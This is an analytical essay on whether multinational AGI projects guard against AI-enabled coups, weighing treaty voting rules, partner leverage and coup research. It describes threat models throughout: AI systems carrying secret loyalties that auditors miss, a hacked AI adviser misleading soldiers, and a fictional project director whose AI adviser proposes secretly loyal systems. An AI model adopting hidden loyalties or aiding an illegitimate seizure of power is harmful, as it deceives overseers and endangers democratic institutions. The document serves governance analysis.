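# Multinational AGI projects as protection against AI-enabled coups

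## What an AI-enabled coup is, and who could attempt one

An AI-enabled coup here means an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, gives the fullest account of the danger. A multinational AGI project is a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Such projects exist so far only as proposals. One reason supporters give for wanting one is that if governments share authority over the most powerful AI, no single president, general or company head can easily use it to take over a state.

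### AGI, model weights and the intelligence explosion

Definitions of AGI vary. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill defines it as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans can do, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. Davidson and his co-authors instead ask when AI will surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. An AI system could in principle do that without meeting MacAskill's definition.

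No system met MacAskill's bar in late 2026, though the best ones already did expert-level work in software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of capability at about the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Progress may not have sped up in the same way in fields where answers are harder to check than in programming or mathematics.

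A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run many copies of the model at once. Davidson and colleagues estimate roughly how many copies the largest AI company could run by 2030. It might command about 10²³ arithmetic operations per second, while estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run roughly a million to ten billion copies around the clock. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even the low end is about the size of a large national army.

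Some of those copies could do AI research. If each generation of models improved the next, progress might become very rapid, in a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. This matters for coups because the project that is ahead when it begins could soon have far better AI than anyone else, including the people who oversee the project.

### Coups and backsliding

Political scientists define "coup" more narrowly than writers on AI do. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions in 14 earlier sources and defined a coup as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They still use this definition in their regularly updated dataset.

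Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup leaves out two kinds of people who can carry out an AI-enabled one. The first is a leader already in office who seizes unconstitutional powers. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 such "self-coups" from their list of candidate events. The second is a private citizen, however rich, who holds no position in the state. Historical counts of coups are therefore a poor guide to how often AI-enabled coups might happen.

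Backsliding is the gradual dismantling of checks on power by leaders already in office. They fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law to give themselves more authority. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in 2025, Davidson gave Venezuela as the most complete example. It was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Backsliding becomes an executive coup when the last real check disappears, though that point is hard to date. Established democracies have a good record of resisting military coups but a worse one against backsliding, and Davidson cited Hungary as a recent case of backsliding.

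### Why coups have needed many people

In the same interview Davidson relied on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh about how military coups succeed or fail. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. A government that most of the army dislikes can survive for years because every soldier expects the rest to defend it. Plotters try to change that expectation. They capture a radio station and announce convincingly that they have already won. Or they call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

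Davidson and colleagues cite coups carried out by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by only ten in Ghana in 1981. A force this small can succeed only if many other people stand aside and then go back to work for the new rulers. Officials must administer, soldiers must obey and workers must produce, and any of them can refuse. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

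Sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence. A ruler whose robots and software can do the work of soldiers, civil servants and factory workers does not need to persuade them, and a strike does little harm if machines can replace the strikers. The army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a tenth of the military's AI systems backing the plotter could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Afterwards, the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

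A coup in one country might also affect others. *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post announcing the report, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and most of it also assumes that armies and governments have deployed it. There is no example of an AI-enabled coup to study, so they argue from incentives and mechanisms, with history as a partial guide.

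### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for AI-enabled coups. Two concern an AI system's "loyalty", which here means whose interests or instructions it serves when these conflict.

An AI system has a *singular loyalty* when it openly puts obedience to one person or a few people above the law and institutions. This can happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's examples, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The head of state insists, plausibly, that armed forces obey their commander-in-chief. The developers therefore train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Davidson thought that a robot army under the president's sole command would violate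 the evident intent of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it.

Developers can try to make AI systems refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic has published a constitution describing how its AI model Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes a passage comparing Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. That is the right sort of rule, but it is hard to write one that works under pressure. Leaders have legitimate authority, and a military will not want weapons that evaluate every order before carrying it out. A commander can also easily fool a system that judges legality from information the commander supplies.

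An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it covertly serves someone other than its apparent user or owner. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a simple backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would work flexibly for its hidden master across many situations, and might deliberately give that person's opponents poor advice. In April 2025 they judged that it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. They expect it to become easier as AI improves. Detection will improve too, and they leave open which will advance faster. A particular worry is that auditors will have weaker AI than the project they audit.

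*Exclusive access* means that a few people have sole use of AI capabilities that would help them seize power. AXRP host Daniel Filan raised the objection that everyone else could use AI to stop them. Perhaps they could if both sides had AI of similar quality, but Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they would. First, fewer projects may be able to compete at the frontier, because costs are rising, because a government may merge the projects for security, or because one project gets far ahead during an intelligence explosion. Second, fewer people within each project may be able to use the best models. Managers will restrict dangerous capabilities, and once AI does the research, they will no longer need to give human researchers access. In the extreme case, one person directs millions of superhuman systems and nobody else knows quite how good they are.

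The risk factors are not equally dangerous on their own. Davidson thought that a head of state could succeed with openly loyal military AI and no special strategic adviser, since the strategy would be obvious. He was much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. He said its most likely use would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the government, which would make it a route to the other two risk factors.

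### Four possible usurpers

Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely people to attempt an AI-enabled coup. It makes sense to split the first group into leaders of company projects and leaders of government projects, who start from very different positions, making four groups in total.

The **head of an AI company** has exclusive access almost by default but has no authority over soldiers. In the report's fictional example, a company automates its own workforce, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture swarms of tiny drones and takes the capital city. More covertly, a company head could build secret loyalties into AI that the military buys, but Davidson saw serious obstacles to this. Somebody might invent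 a better test for such loyalties years later and run it on stored weights. Military equipment would also run on many specialised systems, and keeping hidden control over all of them may be very hard.

A **head of state** may not need to act in secret, because they already command the armed forces and can present each step as a lawful use of that authority. But they don't control the AI at the start. To gain control, they would have to intervene heavily in how companies develop it or bring development under the government. Democratic backsliding could make a coup easier. In one of the fictional cases, a leader with sole use of superhuman political strategists wins landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively, and uses a staged cyberattack to justify emergency powers.

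**Military officers** have the oldest route to a coup, and the report's example of it closely fits Singh's theory. In the example, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers are still human, and the officers use the AI to influence them as earlier plotters used a captured radio station.

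The **head of a government project** may be the most worrying of the four, because that person has a company head's technical control as well as the state's money, its secrecy and direct access to the armed forces. Dr. Nathan Reeves, the central figure in the report's longest example, holds this position.

Davidson and colleagues decline to say how many people in these jobs would try to seize power. They think the most plausible usurper starts out with more moderate aims, and they list motives that include sincere fear of what will happen otherwise.

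### The case of Dr. Reeves

In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority. Its purpose is to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for national security. Reeves receives very broad powers to run the project.

Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that he alone can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he orders it done. Outside organisations test the new systems rigorously and find nothing, because Prometheus is far ahead of everyone else's AI. Soon the US military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that all serve Reeves.

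When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot override the robots, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

This scenario is meant to illustrate how the risk factors combine, not to forecast events. No foreign government has any share in running Prometheus. Quite a lot also has to go wrong. Nobody inside the project can stop Reeves from replacing the staff, nobody outside it has AI good enough to audit his, and the military depends on one supplier. The scenario is useful because these failures happen in a definite order, so readers can ask at each step who might have noticed or refused.

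### Who would build AGI

Someone like Dr. Reeves needs a project like Project Prometheus to run, so the risk depends partly on how countries organise AGI development. Broadly, private firms can build AGI under regulation, a single government can run the project, or several governments can run it together. Forethought's comparison adds a project led by the United Nations, which is a joint government project with a much wider membership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* contrasts its own investment-based model with proposals patterned on the Manhattan Project, the CERN physics laboratory and Intelsat, an organisation that many governments set up to run communications satellites.

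When several governments take part, the host government is the one with the largest share of the project on its territory and under its law, and the others are partner governments. In MacAskill's proposal, the United States would be the host, with half of the project's datacentres, and the other founding countries would split the rest.

Early multinational proposals addressed a different danger. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and have cloud-computing companies enforce the limit. Researchers there would first build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and move on to stronger models only if that worked. All members would share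 the benefits.

The purpose was to prevent loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction and pursues its own goals. Hausenloy and colleagues also worried about misuse, mainly by malicious actors who might steal what the facility produced. They did not discuss what would happen if the facility's director or host government used the AI for their own ends. Yet a monopoly on advanced AI, run in strict secrecy by a small, carefully vetted staff, is close to what Davidson and colleagues later described as exclusive access.

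By January 2026, the concern was influencing the design of such projects. MacAskill's list of goals for an international project includes preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence, to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship.

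## The argument that several governments make a seizure harder

The claim that a shared project would protect against a seizure of power comes from a few texts written between 2024 and January 2026, most of which give it only a few paragraphs. Their conclusions are similar but their arguments differ, so an objection can refute one argument without refuting another.

### Three versions

The earliest version of this argument comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It describes a US-led partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the main Western AI and chip companies would jointly fund the largest training runs. Belfield compares this allied project with a private one and a national one on seven properties, including how prone each is to misuse. Misuse here includes using AI to concentrate power or erode democracy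 inside a democratic country. Belfield ranks the allied project as the least prone to misuse, followed by the private one and then the national one, but ranks the allied project last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield says the field has no consensus on them.

The reasoning behind the misuse ranking starts from the Manhattan Project, an extreme case of secrecy in a national project. The US government put much of the money into an account kept secret from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress, and the public never debated whether to build, test or use the bomb. Belfield thinks an allied project could not be this secret, because several countries would publicly debate such a large expense and allies would want some insight into the project before they paid. People inside the project would have to produce evidence and discuss it with outsiders,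 which would make it harder for one person at the top to make a dangerous decision alone.

Belfield expects that the allies would have no votes and that the US government would probably notify and consult them before deciding for itself. Their influence would come from being able to complain or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". Leaving would hurt the project, because allied countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and also supply researchers and energy. But the threat to leave is strongest before AGI exists, while the host still needs its partners' chips. A usurper who already has the AGI, running in datacentres on US soil as Belfield proposes, has much less reason to care whether an ally such as the Netherlands withdraws.

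Davidson and colleagues give other countries only a small part in preventing coups. If a country centralises AI development, they want legislative committees and courts to oversee the project, "and ideally" allied nations too. They also suggest that countries could share decisions through something like the wartime Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons. Countries could also share power informally by keeping AI development and chip production spread among them. The paper also lists trusted foreign governments among those who should have access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy if developers do not release it publicly. All of these measures would add to domestic checks. But the way of dividing authority that they call particularly promising is to use contracts that give AI companies and governments power over each other.

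William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought relies much more on the partners and gives them formal powers over the most important decisions. He offers two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each country will fear that the others might disempower it, so each will demand checks and balances when they design the project. And few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

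A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why this might matter to people outside the host country. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could have such an advantage that it became a world government in practice. By default, its governing board would have the final say over how its AI behaves. If several governments have meaningful control and one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Forethought claims only that taking this scenario seriously makes a multilateral project more desirable than it would otherwise be, not that the world should build one.

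### The premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but it needs something like the following premises:

1. Sole control of AGI would enable someone to seize power over a state.
2. If several governments share authority over the project, nobody has sole control.
3. The partner governments would notice an attempt to seize power.
4. They would object to it.
5. They could act before it succeeded.
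6. The host government could not simply expel them.
7. The shared project would not create a greater danger than the one it removes.

Belfield mainly argues that partners would notice a plot, because open debate and shared evidence make one hard to hide, and that they could respond by leaving the project. MacAskill says more about why partners would object, and adds votes and technical controls that would let them act on their objections. Davidson and colleagues give the most reason to worry about premise 7, because they think a single project makes coups more likely.

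Premises 2 to 6 must all hold in the same crisis. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The protection could still be useful. Davidson and colleagues think many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. A one-in-three risk of failure might deter an opportunist, but it might not deter a determined plotter or someone who sincerely believes that the alternative is catastrophe.

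*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the fullest case for premise 1. It addresses people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence, and it grants their main assumption, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. But it argues that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. A successful coup would become far more likely, and liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Racing makes this worse because it favours speed and secrecy over public oversight. A national project to protect democracy from a foreign autocracy could therefore destroy democracy at home.

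This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is true. A gradual lead in AI might not be enough to overpower a state. Davidson also doubted in his AXRP interview that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal systems in the army or government.

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to verify that neither is building superintelligence. They do not conclude that allies should share the project, and they count a coalition of democracies that tries to build superintelligence first as part of the racing strategy they reject. Nine governments racing China would still have strong reasons for speed and secrecy, and both would make it harder for the partners to check on the host.

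There is also a logical gap between premise 1 and the conclusion. Even if sole control of AGI is enough for a coup, taking it away prevents the coup only if the plotter has no other way to succeed. That may be true for a company executive with no soldiers, but it is much less obvious for a president who already commands an army.

### Would partner governments object?

The fear of being disempowered is the more robust of MacAskill's two reasons, because it does not depend on the partners being virtuous. A government that cares only about its own survival still has reason to stop a foreign dictator from gaining sole control of superintelligence. This motive should also get stronger as AI becomes more capable, if the partners understand where the technology is heading.

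However, the fear concerns a partner's own position, which could survive even if the host's constitution did not. A president might dissolve the legislature but promise every partner that it will keep its votes, its profits and its sovereignty. A partner that depends on the host for its defence might accept. A far-sighted government would see that the president could break the promise later, when nobody was left to enforce it. But objecting would cause problems immediately, and governments often put up with a bad ally to avoid a crisis. Belfield gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. When discussing whether allies could credibly threaten to build AI without the United States, Belfield notes that the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, and doubts that anyone else could replace it.

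The argument from the median leader depends on probabilities. A footnote in the forum version of the world government note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, assumes a 20% chance that a democratic country's leader has authoritarian impulses at any one time. If *n* countries would have to work together to make the coalition autocratic, the chance is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16% for four countries. The footnote calls the model very simplified.

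We can use the same assumption to quantify MacAskill's claim about the median. If nine leaders each have a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least five of them have such impulses is about 2%, a tenth of the risk of trusting one leader.

The footnote's formula makes a coalition look somewhat safer than it is, because it gives the chance that one particular group of countries all turn authoritarian. For the host and five specific partners, that chance is about 0.006%. But if a host leader can succeed with any five of eight partners, there are 56 possible groups of five, and the chance that the host and at least five partners turn authoritarian is about 0.2%. This is still small, so the correction does not weaken the argument much. The assumption that countries turn authoritarian independently of one another is a much bigger problem.

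### What the survey shows

Forethought also cites survey evidence, though in support of a slightly different claim, that democracies should run the project without giving every country a say. According to the note, 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. If these figures were right, they would suggest that the likely members are unusually resistant to authoritarian rule, which would support premise 4.

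The note does not name the survey, but the 22 countries listed in its footnotes, plus the United States and Australia, are the 24 countries in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew surveyed 3,576 adults in the United States and 27,285 elsewhere between February and May 2023. It asked about rule by the military and rule by a strong leader whom neither parliament nor the courts can obstruct, and counted everyone who thought at least one would be a good way to govern.

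Pew Research Center's headline figure is a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with support ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought gives the same figure for the likely members. Pew's published summary contains no overall figure of 64%. Weighting countries by population might produce something like 64%, because India has far more people than any other country in the survey, but Forethought does not explain its calculation.

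The 31% may still be about right for the likely members. The Independent reported 32% for the United States and 37% for the United Kingdom from the same survey. In South Korea, support was 28% on the left, 36% in the centre and 49% on the right. Germany was probably lower, with 13% among people who disliked the far-right AfD party and 37% among those who liked it. These numbers don't suggest that the likely members are unusual, since the United States and the United Kingdom were both slightly above the median country.

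This survey is only limited evidence in the other direction, because it asked citizens, not leaders, and asked about their own country. Someone who wants a strong leader at home may be horrified by a foreign one with superintelligence. Few people seemed eager to abolish democracy. When Pew Research Center asked an open-ended question about how to improve it, the share proposing a nondemocratic system reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. About eight in ten people across North America, Europe and Australia called military rule a bad system, according to The Independent.

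Most of the support in the likely member countries must therefore be for a leader who can ignore parliament and the courts, which is closer to democratic backsliding than to a military coup. The survey suggests that a leader who wanted to remove checks would find sizeable support in several member countries at once, but it does not show whether partner governments would object to a seizure of power in the host country.

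### When governments change together

An example shows how much independence matters. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them. Suppose the host's leader wants to use the project to seize power and needs five of eight partners to consent. This matches MacAskill's requirement that six of the nine founding members agree to a major decision, if the host counts as one of the six.

If each of the eight partners independently has a 10% chance of consenting, the chance that at least five consent is about one in 2,300.

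Now suppose that a shared political shock, such as a war scare, has a 5% chance of occurring. If it does occur, it raises the probability that each partner consents from 10% to 60%. It does the same to the probability that the host's leader turns against the constitution in the first place. We already know that the host's leader has turned, and this is evidence that the shock has happened. By Bayes' rule, its probability is now

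(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24, or 24%.

With the shock, the chance that at least five of eight partners consent is about 59%. Without it, the chance is still 0.04%. Together these give

0.24 × 0.59 + 0.76 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

That is more than 300 times the first answer. The partners would still refuse in about 86% of cases, so they remain a real obstacle. But their behavior in an ordinary year may be a poor guide to how they would behave in the sort of year that produces a usurper in the host country, which is when their refusal would matter.

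Adding more partners does not help much when they face the shared shock. If the group doubles to sixteen and ten must consent, the chance of a seizure falls only from 14% to 13%. If the partners were independent, it would fall to less than one in a million.

One such shock could be a confrontation with China, which could frighten all of MacAskill's proposed founding members at once, since they are the United States and eight of its allies. Davidson and colleagues expect crises to weaken scrutiny and rush military AI into use. They also expect AI to cause job losses and other upheaval, which could affect every member. Pew Research Center found that in the United Kingdom, 47% of people with below-median incomes supported one of the two authoritarian systems, compared with 27% of people with higher incomes. This comparison cannot show what would happen if many people suddenly became poorer,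 but it is some cause for concern.

The project itself could be another common cause. If all nine governments took strategic advice from the same AI, a person who had made it secretly loyal could mislead all of them together.

The partners' tendency to react alike can also help them resist a seizure. Tanks around the legislature would alarm every democratic government at once, and each would find it easier to object if the others did too. The danger is greater when a seizure looks like a lawful response to an emergency that the partners also face.

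MacAskill wants democracies in charge because each is less likely to favour autocracy. Yet close allies with similar politics are also more likely to change their minds at the same time. A more varied group would be less exposed to any single shock, but would probably include governments that already object less to autocracy.

### Evidence from divided armies

There is no multinational AGI project to study, so the nearest evidence from political science may be research on *counterbalancing*. In counterbalancing, a ruler divides armed force among rival bodies, such as a regular army and a separate guard, to keep any one of them from taking over.

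De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether counterbalancing works, using data on security forces in many countries over time and sixteen case studies. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist and less by making it harder for rival forces to coordinate.

For her 2020 book on the subject, De Bruin assembled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. In a *6+1 Questions* interview for the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she said she had drawn on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, news reports and memoirs by people who took part in coups.

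Counterbalancing has serious limits. Hamilton College's notice *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état* reports that it did not reduce the number of coup attempts. Creating a new force can even provoke an attempt, because the regular army resents its rival. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler sets up a new counterweight. The review also notes limits on how far such data can establish causes, which is a fair worry because rulers who fear a coup are the most likely to divide their forces. A reviewer at the Peace Research Institute Oslo had been "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which he considered consistent with De Bruin's findings. He wanted to see how the results for coup success changed with different measures of counterbalancing.

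Some of this applies to AGI projects. It supports the idea that an independent body with its own reasons to resist can make a seizure fail. It also suggests that those reasons, such as the partners' fear of disempowerment, matter more than procedural obstacles, such as the number of signatures a decision requires. This fits Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers act on their guesses about who will win. If a partner government can credibly promise to resist, people inside the host country may be less likely to assume that the plotter has already succeeded.

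Rival armed forces seem to have defeated plotters more than they deterred them, which is less encouraging for Davidson and colleagues' hope that safeguards will stop opportunists from trying at all. The rise in risk after a ruler creates a new force also suggests that a company head or president who is about to lose sole control of an AGI project might try to seize power before the agreement takes effect. This is speculative, but it is a reason to settle the terms before anyone has AI powerful enough to make a seizure possible.

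Partner governments differ from a rival guard in two large ways. The guard is armed and already in the country, while the partners are abroad and have only some authority over a technical project. They could threaten force, but that would be an extraordinary step against a nuclear-armed host.

The other difference is that rulers use counterbalancing to protect themselves from their own armies. The research is therefore mostly about plots by officers. It offers little evidence about how to stop a head of state, who in these cases is usually the person creating the rival force. Surviving the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey gave President Erdoğan an opportunity to remove checks on his power. De Bruin noted in the same interview that Erdoğan then purged the military and public service, arrested opponents and closed media organisations.

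### What shared authority adds against each usurper

How much harder partner governments make a seizure of power depends on what the plotter still needs. The table below covers the case most favourable to the argument, in which the partners have real authority and use it.

| Who attempts the seizure | What shared authority adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Several governments oversee the company's work for the project. The company head cannot win them all over by capturing one. | Staff or AI systems could insert a secret loyalty that no government's auditors can find. |
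| Head of a government project | The director answers to more than one government, and cannot easily keep the best AI for personal use. This is probably the largest gain. | The director could replace human staff with loyal AI and conceal what the newest models can do. |
| Military officers | Partners can object to giving the host's forces the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking tools. | Officers could misuse weapons and AI advisers that the host's forces already have. |
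| Head of state | Partners can refuse to let the host's leader use the project's newest models to seize power. | The leader could use the host's own military AI, or dismantle checks with the help of ordinary models. |

Dr. Reeves, the project director in the coup report's longest example, would have found it harder to seize power if other governments had been partners in the project. His plan might have failed early if foreign officials had been able to question his staffing decisions and test his systems with AI as good as his own.

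A head of state has more options. If the host's armed forces have already bought thousands of autonomous weapons that put the president's orders above the law, the president can order a coup without asking the AGI project for anything. MacAskill's draft treaty addresses part of this problem by letting members restrict the principles that the project's AI follows, such as by forbidding loyalty to any single country or person. But the rule would bind only the project's own models, and military systems might use others. The draft treaty requires approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a threshold that the project could later change. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. A host could therefore train a model with up to fifty times as much computation as GPT-4 without its partners' permission.

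The president could also have new weapons built. Davidson and colleagues describe how a head of state might abuse military procurement to acquire a personal guard of AI-controlled systems. Partner governments may have no right to inspect the host's defence contracts, and it is hard to imagine the United States giving them that right.

Backsliding requires even less from the project. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. As Davidson and colleagues point out, cheap AI labour would let a leader expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against opponents. The leader could also replace civil servants who might refuse an improper order, including those who run elections. AI that is good at routine legal and administrative work could do much of this, and the host would probably have such AI long before anyone built AGI.

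Partner governments could still put pressure on such a leader, for example by holding back new models or threatening to leave. But this would disrupt a project that they also depend on, over what the host would call its own domestic politics. If they waited until the last domestic check was gone, the new autocrat would already hold the host's seat on the project's board, which carries a majority of the votes on ordinary decisions under MacAskill's rules.

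## What partner governments could block: votes, split weights and off-switches

Partner governments can stop a seizure of power only if they hold something that the host needs or cannot override. In Belfield's allied project, they are consulted and free to leave. MacAskill's plan adds votes, which are meant to be backed by physical control over the trained model and the computers that run it.

### Consultation and withdrawal

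A partner with a right to consultation gets information and a hearing. In Belfield's project, participants would have to tell one another when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and how much computing power and what data it would use. A partner could then object before the model existed. But if the US government went ahead anyway, the partner could do little except leave.

Belfield gives the allies' threat to walk out some weight because they could put their chips, researchers and energy into a rival project. Even a weaker rival would slow the American project relative to China's. Forethought lists harsher threats that allies might use to bring the United States into a shared project. They could refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines, sell to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI, or close their markets to its products. Partners who had left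 the project could take the same steps.

All these measures only delay the next generation of models, so they are of little use against a usurper who already has AGI. They also hurt the whole host country, including the people there who are trying to stop the usurper. The partners also have very uneven leverage. New Zealand's departure would not be a serious blow, but the Netherlands' would, because it is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

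Leaving can even help the host. Suppose a project has nine founding members, and a decision needs the approval of two thirds of them. Four members who object can block it as long as they stay. If they leave and the rule then counts only the remaining five, four votes are enough to pass it.

### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill calls his project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation he models it on. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

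Voting power is based on equity. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. The plan reserves another 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries may vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. MacAskill intends this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise and because he wants quick decisions. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine.

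Any four founders can therefore block a major decision, however little equity they own. Canada, New Zealand, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop a release that the United States and everyone else wanted. The United States can also block any major decision alone, because the others never have more than 48% of the votes.

The six-of-nine rule protects against a coup more than any other part of the voting system. A usurper in the White House would need five other governments to agree before the project could, for example, rewrite the principles its AI follows. However, the rule wouldn't block actions that don't need the other governments' permission.

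### When the founders' rule goes missing

The draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's proposal leaves out the founders' rule. It requires only two thirds of the vote share for a major decision, so the exact distribution of votes matters much more.

Suppose companies buy the whole 23%. They have no votes, so only 77% of the equity counts, and the United States holds 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of it. That is just above two thirds, so the United States could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

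The same thing could happen before any company bought a share. The project sells the 23% in stages, so only 77% of its equity might have owners at the start. Once voting countries had bought one percentage point of the 23, the American share would fall to exactly two thirds (52 ÷ 78). If they bought slightly more, the United States would need help to pass a major decision, but one friendly government with a small holding could provide it.

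It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing would have a vote. The board of governors would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. If 150 countries shared the half of the reserve that MacAskill would divide equally, each would get about 0.03%. Few would get above 1% even after adding the other half, which he would divide by population.

Another reading of the proposal mostly avoids these problems. Its summary gives the United States 52% of the *votes*, not only 52% of the equity. If that share is fixed, the United States always needs about 14.7 more percentage points of the vote, no matter who buys the rest of the equity.

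| How the votes count | US share of the vote | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All equity votes, because countries buy the whole 23% | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Companies buy the whole 23% and cannot vote | 67.5% | Nothing |
| As above, and countries in good standing cannot vote either | 77.6% | Nothing |
| The US share is fixed at 52% of votes | 52% | 14.7 points |

Finding 14.7 points could be fairly hard. If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. If any of those eight refused, the United States would need votes from other members.

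MacAskill warns that he is almost certainly wrong about many specifics, and he may have forgotten to copy the founders' rule into the treaty. But that rule is the only voting protection that holds in every row of the table, so a partner government negotiating such a treaty should insist on it before arguing about equity.

### What would never come to a vote

The draft treaty counts these as major decisions:

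- which AI company gets the contract to develop AGI
- what limits to put on the AI's constitution
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to refuse a country that wants to join
- whether a country outside the project is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Members would also need a supermajority to adopt a policy on how to scale up AI development safely.

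This list covers what leaves the project fairly well but is much weaker on what happens inside it. The most dangerous model in a coup may be one that the project has trained but not released, and that a few people are already using. "When to deploy a model" might cover such use, but the treaty does not define deployment. A director could say that using the model for internal research or strategic advice is only testing. The drafters could fix this by requiring a vote before anyone uses a new model for anything except specified tests.

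Allocation of computing power isn't on the list. The American majority would presumably decide it as an ordinary matter, or the project's managers might decide it without asking the board. A director could then give a tenth of the machines to a secret task without needing any foreign votes.

Choosing the project's head is also not among the major decisions. Founders would vote on which company gets the contract, but the company would normally choose its own chief executive. If the board of governors appointed a director instead, a simple majority would probably be enough, so the United States could fill the post alone. In the story of Dr. Reeves, neither his appointment nor his replacement of human researchers with AI would have needed a major decision. His order to make every future system secretly loyal to him would have broken the treaty's rule against loyalty to one person, assuming the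 members had adopted that rule, but he could give the order without a vote.

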